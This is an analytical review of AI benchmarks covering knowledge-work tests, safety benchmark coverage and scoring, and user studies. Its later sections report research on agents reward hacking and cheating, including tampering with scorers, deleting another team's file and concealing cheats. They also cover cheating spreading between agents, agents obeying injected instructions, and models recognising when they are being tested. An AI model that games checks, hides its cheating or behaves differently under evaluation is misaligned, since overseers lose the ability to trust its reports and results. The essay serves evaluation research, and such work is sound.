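The grading covers only part of the work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines a GDPval task in which the model, acting as a federal grant manager, builds a tool for assessing applicants' risk. The prompt asks for a tool that works for every type of applicant, but the public scoring guide has no item for this. The guide also requires a yes/no question on every topic, although the prompt makes an exception for conflicts of interest. These problems mainly affect scores based on the guide, since the experts who compare whole documents may notice what it misses. In a real grants office, someone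 would also have to approve the tool and file a record of the decision. GDPval isn't presented as a test of these steps, so their absence is a gap in coverage rather than a fault in the test.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives agents whole freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. This standard is demanding and easy to understand, but a near miss counts the same as a useless file. Much salaried work lacks the brief, deliverable and end date of a freelance project, so even a perfect score would not show how an agent would do as a permanent member of staff. Wang and colleagues had only nine of the index's tasks to map, too few to tell how broad the full set is.

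*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to take over each duty in their occupation. The team kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages, and built 130 tasks for 35 of them. For reporters, GDPval has the agent edit a story from a packet of sources that somebody has already assembled. JobBench instead has the agent check facts, the duty reporters most want to hand over, by comparing several years of water-quality data with government guidance and working out which communities are at high risk.

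JobBench tasks have an average of 35.6 pass-or-fail criteria each, linked into chains. An agent earns the points for a chain only if it passes every criterion in it, so a correct figure reached by a wrong inference earns nothing. A language model grades the work. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of a stronger model and found them within 0.7% of each other, but this doesn't show whether either model agrees with a human expert.

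Claude Opus 4.7, running in the agent program Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the harder half of JobBench's tasks, the highest of 36 set-ups. Scores depend on the agent program as well as the model. GPT-5.2 scored 34.3% in one program and 27.6% in another.

JobBench excludes duties that could not be turned into digital tasks or evaluated. It keeps a remaining task only if several test agents, between them, passed more than 90% of its scoring chains at least once. This filter removes broken tasks, but it also removes sound tasks that no current agent can complete. JobBench can therefore show how reliably agents do feasible work, but it provides little information about work that is still beyond them.

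Realistic tasks don't guarantee realistic checks of the results. Hua and colleagues also audited all 25 public "Integration" tasks in APEX-SWE, a benchmark of commercially valuable software work. In one, the agent must write a script that uploads a file of users to a storage service. The researchers wrote three faulty scripts: one uploaded five invented users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. In 13 of the 25 tasks, an agent could alter content from the source data and still pass. This is a validity fault by the definitions used here, and one extra line of test code fixed it in the user file task.

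In all of these benchmarks, the agent receives a settled request. *FDE-Gym* (2026) is meant to test the work that comes before the request is settled. Its sources may contradict each other or be out of date, and the client may ask for the wrong thing. The score is the improvement in a business measure, minus a penalty for every question the agent asks the client. Models that solve up to 88%, 90% and 61% of the tasks in three other public benchmarks score between 0.19 and 0.56 here. The scales differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder the work is. The design begins to test dealings with other people, which Wang and colleagues found almost nobody was testing.

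### Models are outgrowing the tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too high for it to separate them. Li and colleagues already describe GDPval as nearly saturated, with leading scores above 70. The Remote Labor Index had the opposite problem when it appeared in October 2025, because even the best agent scored only 2.5%. It now separates the leading models well. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at about 21%. JobBench's top score of 45.9% comes from an older model than any of these, so it is out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

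Saturation is most advanced in the areas with the most tests. The evaluation group METR rates models by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model passed nearly everything in METR's suite, and such results can show that a horizon is long but not how long. METR also had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had estimated the human time instead of measuring it.

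METR responded with a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried them. The rest of the report's title describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

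Money is one reason. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new tasks, which take a human 32 hours each, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. At METR's rate of doubling, a model with a 27-hour time horizon would reach 32 hours in less than a month.

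The other reason is that the abilities still in doubt are the ones that are hard to score. METR included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, which its researchers then assessed, and grading philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded arguments less well than humans did. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the models are behind on these tasks but not at a fixed limit. Employers still can't use a time horizon from checkable tasks to work out how far behind models are in management or law.

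### The case for concentrating on code

There is a good case for the emphasis on programming. Software is a general tool, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that writes good code can build a budget model or analyse medical records, so progress in programming may carry over to other work. Code is also easy to grade because a program can run the tests, and a large, reliable coding benchmark may be more useful than a small legal one whose graders disagree. Programming and research are also the right skills to watch for anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development.

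If the argument from generality is right, systems that do well on computing work should also do well on other work. JobBench's results allow a rough check, and they broadly support this, since the strongest systems lead in most fields. But the computing score is a poor predictor of scores in particular fields. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 score almost the same on computing occupations, at 39.2% and 39.4%, but they score 38.8% and 30.5% on management tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats Claude Opus 4.5 by three points on computing but trails it by 14 on administrative work. The harder half of JobBench has only 65 tasks for all its occupations, so luck may explain part of these differences. They are still large enough that an office manager should want to see the administrative score.

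Ease of grading affects what models learn as well as what testers measure, which weakens it as a reason for choosing test tasks. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, and this works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If so, coding benchmarks test the work at which models are improving fastest, and buyers who generalise from them will tend to expect too much of models on other work.

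A developer tracking the pace of progress, or a safety team watching for automated AI research, can therefore reasonably put most of its testing effort into code. But a law firm can't learn from coding tests whether a model can do its drafting, and the cost of grading only partly excuses the lack of a test that would show this. In GDPval, experts already compare documents that no program could grade, and a firm about to hand its drafting to a model employs people who could do the same with fifty of its own files.

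## Which safety risks are tested and how the scores are built

People who test models for safety must first decide which harms to look for, and some of those harms have never happened. A law firm testing a model's drafting, by contrast, can recognise a bad contract. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which show the harms testers have chosen so far.

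| What the benchmark does | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a known risk with preset triggers | 170 | ToxiGen, which uses established prompts to draw out toxic text |
| Searches for new forms of a known risk | 33 | GPTFuzz, which generates new jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) |
| Applies a documented machine-learning failure to safety | 5 | CARNOVEL, which tests models on data unlike their training data |
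| Looks for risks that nobody has foreseen | 2 | LLMArena, in which several agents interact and may start to behave like a herd |

The reviewers searched conference papers and preprints for keywords, then read benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped revealing new kinds of practice. That happened after 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. This method is good for finding what kinds of fault exist but weaker for measuring how common each one is, because the sample isn't random. The reviewers treat their counts as indicative. Still, if the true split were even, sampling error could not plausibly produce a count of 170 against 2.

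Part of the imbalance comes from the format, because benchmark designers have to know what they are looking for before they write the tasks. Unforeseen failures are more likely to turn up in red-teaming, most of which never becomes a benchmark. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, lists 19 public red-teaming competitions since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations. But the competitors are mostly looking for new ways to trigger harms that the organisers have already named, which is closer to what the 33 benchmarks do than to what the two do.

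The review recommends that benchmark makers state which risks each benchmark excludes and which conditions it assumes. It found such a statement in 72 of the 210 benchmarks. Adding one takes almost no effort and would stop some buyers from treating a jailbreak score as a general safety score. AIR 2024, a benchmark based on eight government regulations and 16 company policies, goes further by comparing its categories with those of three earlier benchmarks. The broadest of the three covers 71% of the categories at the third level of AIR 2024's taxonomy. But makers can list only the gaps they know about, and AIR 2024 would also miss a risk that no regulator or company had written down.

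For those risks, the review recommends more open-ended search. In one of its examples, researchers had a language model write the tests and found failures they hadn't set out to find, such as models telling users what they wanted to hear. The results of such searches are hard to compare across models, because a team that finds more failures may simply have searched harder. A sensible approach is to search openly, then add each failure found to a fixed, numbered version of a test that everyone can run.

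The gap in the third row should be the easiest to close, because researchers already know how to measure how a model behaves when it is given unfamiliar data or when its test questions have leaked into its training data. They have mostly published this work as research on robustness or ethics, and few safety benchmarks use it.

### Pass rates without severity

For 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. A model that fails five tests in a hundred by using crude language gets the same 95% score as one that fails five by explaining how to make nerve gas.

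Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgement, use ratings from a language model, or give no reason. Without a justification, readers can't tell how much worse a failure rated 4 is than one rated 2.

A pass rate also leaves out how often the situation arises in real use. The review proposes a correction for this:

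estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

The formula should give the fraction of all requests that fall into a harmful category and get an answer. The review demonstrates it with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku from AIR 2024 and category shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. The last column below shows the formula's result for each row of the review's main table.

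| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Printed result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The last two printed results are wrong for their rows. For violence, the formula gives 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015. For sexual content, it gives 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.0090. Sexual content therefore comes first, but the printed table puts violence first by a factor of almost ten.

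In the review's appendix, the refusal rate is 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence. The main table mistakenly swaps these two rates and the results calculated from them. The corrected frequencies are 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence. A safety team that relied on the main table would have prioritized the wrong category.

### What the correction assumes

The multiplication works only if the test prompts resemble real requests about the topic. AIR 2024's prompts are requests that a model should refuse, but a real conversation about violence may also be a crime story or a question about a war. Suppose that out of 1,000 real requests about violence, 100 resemble the test prompts and 900 are harmless. A model that refuses 84.8% of the test prompts would give about 15 harmful answers. The formula gives 152 because it applies the test's failure rate to the 900 harmless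 requests too.

The error can also go in the opposite direction, because someone who spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages may succeed more often than a blunt test prompt would. The formula counts every answer that isn't a clear refusal as a failure, although AIR 2024 has a separate score for ambiguous replies. The people whose queries are in WildChat also weren't using Claude 3 Haiku. The review acknowledges that WildChat is a biased sample, but the example does achieve its stated aim of showing that prevalence can change the results.

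The review also says that the correction preserves the ranking of models, but this holds only within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same share. Averaged over the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85% of test prompts and the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model refuses 83%, so Opus looks slightly safer. When the categories are weighted by prevalence and added up, Opus answers about 200 requests in these categories for every 10,000 real requests, while Llama answers about 137. More than 90% of the Opus total is sexual content, so a regulator concerned about extremism would learn very little from it.

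Prevalence therefore needs severity beside it, and the review tries out two ways of adding it. One puts a price on failures. For copyright requests to GPT-4 Turbo, it multiplies the following:

failure rate × share of such requests × chance that a failure leads to a claim × requests per year × cost per claim

For a service with 1,000 daily users, that is 0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3.65 million × $31,591, or about $14,000 a year, which the review rounds to $10,000. The inputs are rough. The 1% is the share of queries on any subject that use known jailbreak patterns, since nobody knows how many concern copyright. The $31,591 is the midpoint of US damages awards on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost needs the ordinary mean, which a few enormous awards pull upwards. If the awards are roughly lognormal with the spread the review gives, the mean is about $400,000 and the annual cost is about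 $180,000. A company can still replace any of these five numbers with its own, which it can't do with a bare failure rate.

The other attempt concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. Its severity scale has a clinical basis, because experts converted the four action levels of an existing assessment tool into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the review estimates that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5.

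The difference comes from the number of users. The review estimates that ChatGPT has about 20 times as many of these conversations as Claude, so the estimated harm per conversation is about 30% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. A public health agency deciding which company to call first needs the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation and could easily conclude the opposite of what it shows from the headline. Both figures depend on a language model's grades, which exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled answers.

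### One name for several measurements

Two benchmarks that each report a "safety score" may calculate it differently. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018, along with how they calculate their results, and found that benchmarks often use the same name for different calculations.

NESSiE's Safe Score is the share of cases in which a model withholds information it has been told to keep secret, which the benchmark checks by searching the answer for keywords. A model that refuses to say anything gets a perfect Safe Score. NESSiE's joint score also requires the model to give authorised information in a matching case, so silence earns nothing. CASTLE's Safety Score combines equally weighted components to measure how safe a model's answers are for a particular user. The NESSiE and CASTLE scores cannot be converted into each other. A model that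 scores 90% on NESSiE kept the secret in nine cases out of ten, while a 90% on CASTLE could include a serious weakness in one component that the others make up for.

Benchmarks also calculate "attack success rate" in different ways. Some count every successful jailbreak, some count repeated uses of one strategy only once, and others grade the harm in the answer. A high refusal rate is good only if the prompts were harmful.

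Solanke proposes that every benchmark come with a standard entry stating exactly what it counts, who or what does the judging, how it combines the results and where it departs from the usual definition. A registry of these entries would let a buyer see within a minute that the two safety scores aren't comparable. Makers of new benchmarks could also use it to adopt an existing definition instead of inventing another.

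The catalogue also lists 137 stale code repositories on GitHub and 96 stale datasets on Hugging Face. A repository without recent updates isn't necessarily broken, and a fixed set of questions may not need any. But safety tests become outdated faster than most, because developers patch the jailbreaks and companies withdraw the models that benchmarks used as judges. A high score on an old set of attacks may show only that the developer has seen them.

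Solanke wants the research community to treat maintenance as part of a benchmark's quality. But researchers get credit for publishing a benchmark and very little for maintaining it, so it is unclear who would do the work. The duty would be easier to enforce if it fell on those who rely on the results. For example, a regulator that accepts a benchmark as evidence could require that it has been checked recently, and help pay for the checking.

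Gray Swan keeps its tests current by running its own benchmarks on new models, dating the results and publishing a list of changes. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this means outsiders can't check the questions as they could with a public repository, even an outdated one.

### Is the problem fragmentation or scarcity?

Solanke argues that the field already has plenty of benchmarks and that its main problem is fragmentation. This is convincing for toxicity and jailbreaks. Another jailbreak test with its own definition of success would add little, but a shared definition would make existing tests more useful.

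The evidence for the general claim is weaker. The clashing names are only examples, and Solanke acknowledges that a full count across the catalogue would strengthen the case. The total of 195 benchmarks also doesn't show whether any particular risk has enough of them. Solanke notes that measuring several risks important to deployment depends on newer or more specialised tests.

For the most serious risks, the main problem seems to be a scarcity of tests rather than fragmentation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that there are no settled ways to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but she points out that training may have taught the models to game them. Standard definitions can't help much when nobody knows what a good measurement would be. Fragmentation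 is the main problem where tests are plentiful, which is mostly among the known risks covered by the 170 benchmarks.

### Agent-safety benchmarks

An agent can delete files or send money, so its failures do more than produce bad text. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* checked 40 agent-safety benchmarks against ten kinds of risk and recorded whether each risk was a main target or covered only incidentally.

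| Risk | Benchmarks with this as a main target |
|---|---|
| Interactions among several agents | 9 |
| Corrupted or lost memory | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the agent reads) | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Carrying out harmful requests | 4 |
| Breaking rules to reach a goal | 4 |
| Harm to the agent's surroundings | 3 |
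| Robustness | 0 |

Robustness here includes whether an agent behaves safely when someone rewords a request, and whether an early mistake grows over a long task. Seven benchmarks partly cover robustness, but none has it as a main target. Bench-2-CoP found no questions on self-replication, but the matrix lists RepliBench, which has 86 tasks on it.

Some risks that have several benchmarks are still tested narrowly. Of the seven benchmarks that cover memory, six are devoted to it, and all six test attacks, such as planting false information in an agent's records. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space. This loss can happen without an attacker, and any agent that works for long enough will have to summarise. The three benchmarks for harm to surroundings all concern household robots, so damage to shared software or online services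 has no dedicated test.

One researcher assigned all the ratings. Three language models then checked them and suggested no change to 99.1%. The paper says this figure probably overstates reliability because the models could see the existing ratings. The zero for robustness depends partly on how the researcher distinguished a main target from an incidental one.

The paper also compared 12 models on four benchmarks to check whether the tests rank the models' safety similarly: AgentHarm (harmful requests), AgentDojo and InjecAgent (both prompt injection), and ODCV-Bench (breaking rules under pressure to hit a target). Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). It was 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results, below the 0.25 that random rankings on four tests would average.

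This result is less reliable than it looks, because ten of those 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so the benchmark hardly ranks them. The AgentDojo results are also odd. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obey 100% of the injected instructions there but none on InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. The paper's explanation is that very capable agents follow every instruction they meet, but that is inconsistent with the zeros on InjecAgent.

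In the paper, the AgentDojo figure is one minus a "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the whole column would be inverted. Reversing it in the published table raises W from about 0.19 (calculated from the rounded scores, allowing for ties) to about 0.56, which would be moderate agreement. Someone should check the column's direction before anyone cites the result as proof that safety tests contradict each other.

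Even if the benchmarks do rank models differently, that wouldn't show that they are faulty. A model can refuse harmful requests from its user and still obey instructions hidden in an email, because refusing such requests and ignoring hidden instructions take different abilities. A buyer therefore needs a result for each risk the agent will face.

That affects one of the paper's proposals, a common set of eight to ten benchmarks covering every category. Such a set would make models easier to compare, as long as nobody averages the results into one number. For robustness, the paper proposes writing at least five rewordings of every test case, repeating the runs, and reporting how much the results vary. Existing benchmarks could adopt this without new scenarios, and it would begin to fill the only empty row in the table. The paper also recommends reporting usefulness alongside safety. An agent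 that does nothing can get a perfect safety score on the 24 of 40 benchmarks that leave usefulness out.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's tracker appeared in December 2026 and includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

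GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the highest. Models from the same developer can also differ widely. Gray Swan lists Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

The score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so each contributes up to four percentage points. A model that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8.0%, the same as a model that cheats in 8% of the runs of every scenario. A user could avoid the cheating by not giving the first model those two kinds of task, but would have to monitor the second model on every kind. With a score for each scenario, the user could tell the two models apart.

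A low rate in these scenarios also doesn't guarantee a low rate in others. In July 2026, UK AISI found that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Many models looked up published solutions online.

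Earlier audits of cyber tests reported far lower figures, 0.3% and 3.4%. The definitions explain some of the difference. The 0.3% is a share of all logs from the benchmark Cybench, including failed attempts, while the 3.4% and 37.1% are shares of successes. The audits also covered different models. "Cheating rate", like "safety score", can therefore refer to different measures, so a registry entry for it would need to state the denominator. The entry should also include the prompt, because the strictest warning Kouremetis tried reduced models' propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although warnings made four models cheat more.

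Detecting cheating is another source of error, since human inspectors and language-model judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) proposes building into each task a cheat that a program can detect automatically, which gives a reliable count of how many agents use it. The method works best alongside human or model judges, because it does not detect other shortcuts.

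Gray Swan lists reward hacking under loss of control. The reasoning is that small cheats are a warning about what a model would do when more is at stake (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). That is plausible for models with high rates of reward hacking. Low rates are harder to interpret because, as Cotra points out, a developer may have trained a model not to cheat on tests of this type. Private test items prevent memorisation, but they don't stop a developer from training on similar tasks.

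The published rate doesn't measure severity either, because it counts every cheat equally. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and grades them by severity. It found that 40.7% involved no real damage and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. These rates aren't reliable, because the reports are unverified and a language model assigned the labels. But a company could tolerate many failures of the first kind and almost none of the second, and Gray Swan could grade its 25 scenarios in the same way.

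Companies also increasingly run agents in teams, where cheating rates measured on single agents may be far too low. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so when that cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

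## Test conditions that differ from use

Testing agents alone and then running them in teams is one of several ways tests differ from use. Most tests involve no user, and many are run on a bare model instead of the product people use. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which matters if they behave differently when they recognise one.

### Answers without a user

In a typical test, a researcher gives the model a complete, well-written question and grades the answer. An ordinary user has to decide what to mention, make sense of the reply and act on it. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the model could have given the right answer. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) observes that AI assurance almost everywhere judges a model's outputs rather than their effects in the world.

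*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the difference between test conditions and use matters in medicine. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

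The team then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one based on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The team collected 600 responses per group. It also gave the same scenarios and questions directly to the models.

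| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

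The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. At that ratio, if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

The table also shows where information got lost. Averaged over the three models, the success rate fell from 94.9% to 68.6% when a participant described the problem, then by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer. The larger loss therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were right, so participants chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance.

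Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

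The 60-point gap in naming conditions may overstate the problem. The researchers counted an answer as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list and didn't penalise wrong ones, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being right. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may well have named more. The comparison on course of action is fairer because every answer had to be one of five options. The average gap there is at least 12 points, although the gap for Llama 3 alone could be due to chance. Even so, the chatbots gave no measurable help beyond what people already had at home.

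The team checked whether either of two cheaper tests could have predicted this. For one, they took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that matched the conditions in the scenarios. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%.

They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. When simulated patients chose the right course ten points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only two or three points more often. For naming conditions,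 the two groups' results were unrelated. Simulated users may still help find crude faults in a chatbot, but these results don't justify using them in place of people.

The participants were not ill, so they weren't deciding under the stress of real symptoms. All the medical conditions were common, and chatbots might be more useful for rare diseases that people don't think to search for.

### The cost of testing with people

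The most common objection to user studies is that they take too long. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026, when newer models had overtaken all three, so the scores in the table are out of date. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. The finding that MedQA and the simulated patients failed to predict human results is more lasting, though it too could change if newer chatbots ask better questions.

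Data collection took less than eight weeks, and most of the delay came afterwards. Collection was also cheap, at £2.25 per participant, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. That excludes platform fees and the time of seven doctors, but a team testing the next model can reuse the doctors' scenarios and answers. A rerun would need about 390 responses in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 43% to 53% in the share of responses that choose the correct course of action, at the usual 5% significance level. That is around 200 people per group if each does two scenarios. A developer could do this before a release, as long as the scenarios stayed out of the training data.

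Such studies are rare in medicine, as are tests on real patient records. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies and found that 5% used data from real patient care. Licensing exams and similar tests of knowledge were far more common. Testing on records would show how a tool handles the abbreviations, omissions and contradictions of a real clinic, which a hospital needs to know when judging a tool for its doctors. It wouldn't show whether patients understand the answers, so a public health service needs to test a patient chatbot with people.

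*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models instructions one piece at a time over several turns of conversation. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once, because they tended to guess early and stick to the guess. The users were simulated, so the size of the drop with real people is uncertain. The experiment reproduces the problem of the 16 incomplete first messages, which a benchmark of complete questions excludes by design.

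Some harms take weeks to appear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The participants chose how much to use it, so people who were already lonely may have used it more. Grading the chatbot's answers could not have revealed this pattern, because emotional dependence is a change in the person. To measure it, a developer would have to question the same people repeatedly, starting with a pilot group before release and continuing afterwards.

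### Products built around the same model

A user's question reaches the model through a product, and each part of the product can change the result. The operator tells the model what to do and avoid. Retrieval adds documents to the question, and an out-of-date document can cause a wrong answer where the model would otherwise be right. Tools determine which actions the model can take, and filters block some requests and answers.

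On JobBench, GPT-5.2 scored about a fifth lower in one agent program than in another. An employer who saw only the higher score and then ran the model in the other program would get worse results than expected.

Filters can matter even more. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A hacking score for one therefore doesn't apply to the other. Suppose that a model answers 20% of dangerous requests and a filter catches 90% of those answers. The product then gives a dangerous answer to only 2% of requests, a tenth of the rate found by testing the model alone. This calculation holds only if the filter catches every kind of answer equally well. An attacker will look for wording that gets past both the model and the filter, so the true rate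 against that attacker could be much closer to 20%.

Evaluators often turn a model's safeguards off on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. This makes sense if the aim is to find out how dangerous the model could be, for example if someone stole it. But a regulator can't use the result to judge how much help an ordinary customer could get.

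Flaws in a product can also hide what its model can do. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanies a release, on an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. The teams had significant practical difficulties that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model, so the exercise may have underestimated how much the same model would help with better software.

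A developer can't test every product built on its model because there are too many. Four sets of instructions, three sets of tools and two filters make 24 different systems from one model. The developer can, however, publish the exact set-up beside each score and change one part at a time to see which parts matter. An organisation that deploys the model has an easier job because it has only one system to test, but it will need to test again whenever the supplier changes a part.

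### How researchers detect that a model recognises a test

The simplest way to measure how often a model recognises a test is to read its reasoning before each answer and count how often it mentions one. This gives a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mentions have become common in some models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that they rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

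Another way to test whether models can tell evaluations from real use is to ask them. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and had 12 models answer up to five questions about where each one came from. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation. The team then calculated each model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two models from other developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

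These scores depend partly on the transcripts used. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that every model they tried rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of the models doing the sorting. A set of questions that works well for one model can also be nearly useless for another. Most importantly, asking a model whether something is a test shows whether it can tell, but not whether it would have raised the question unprompted.

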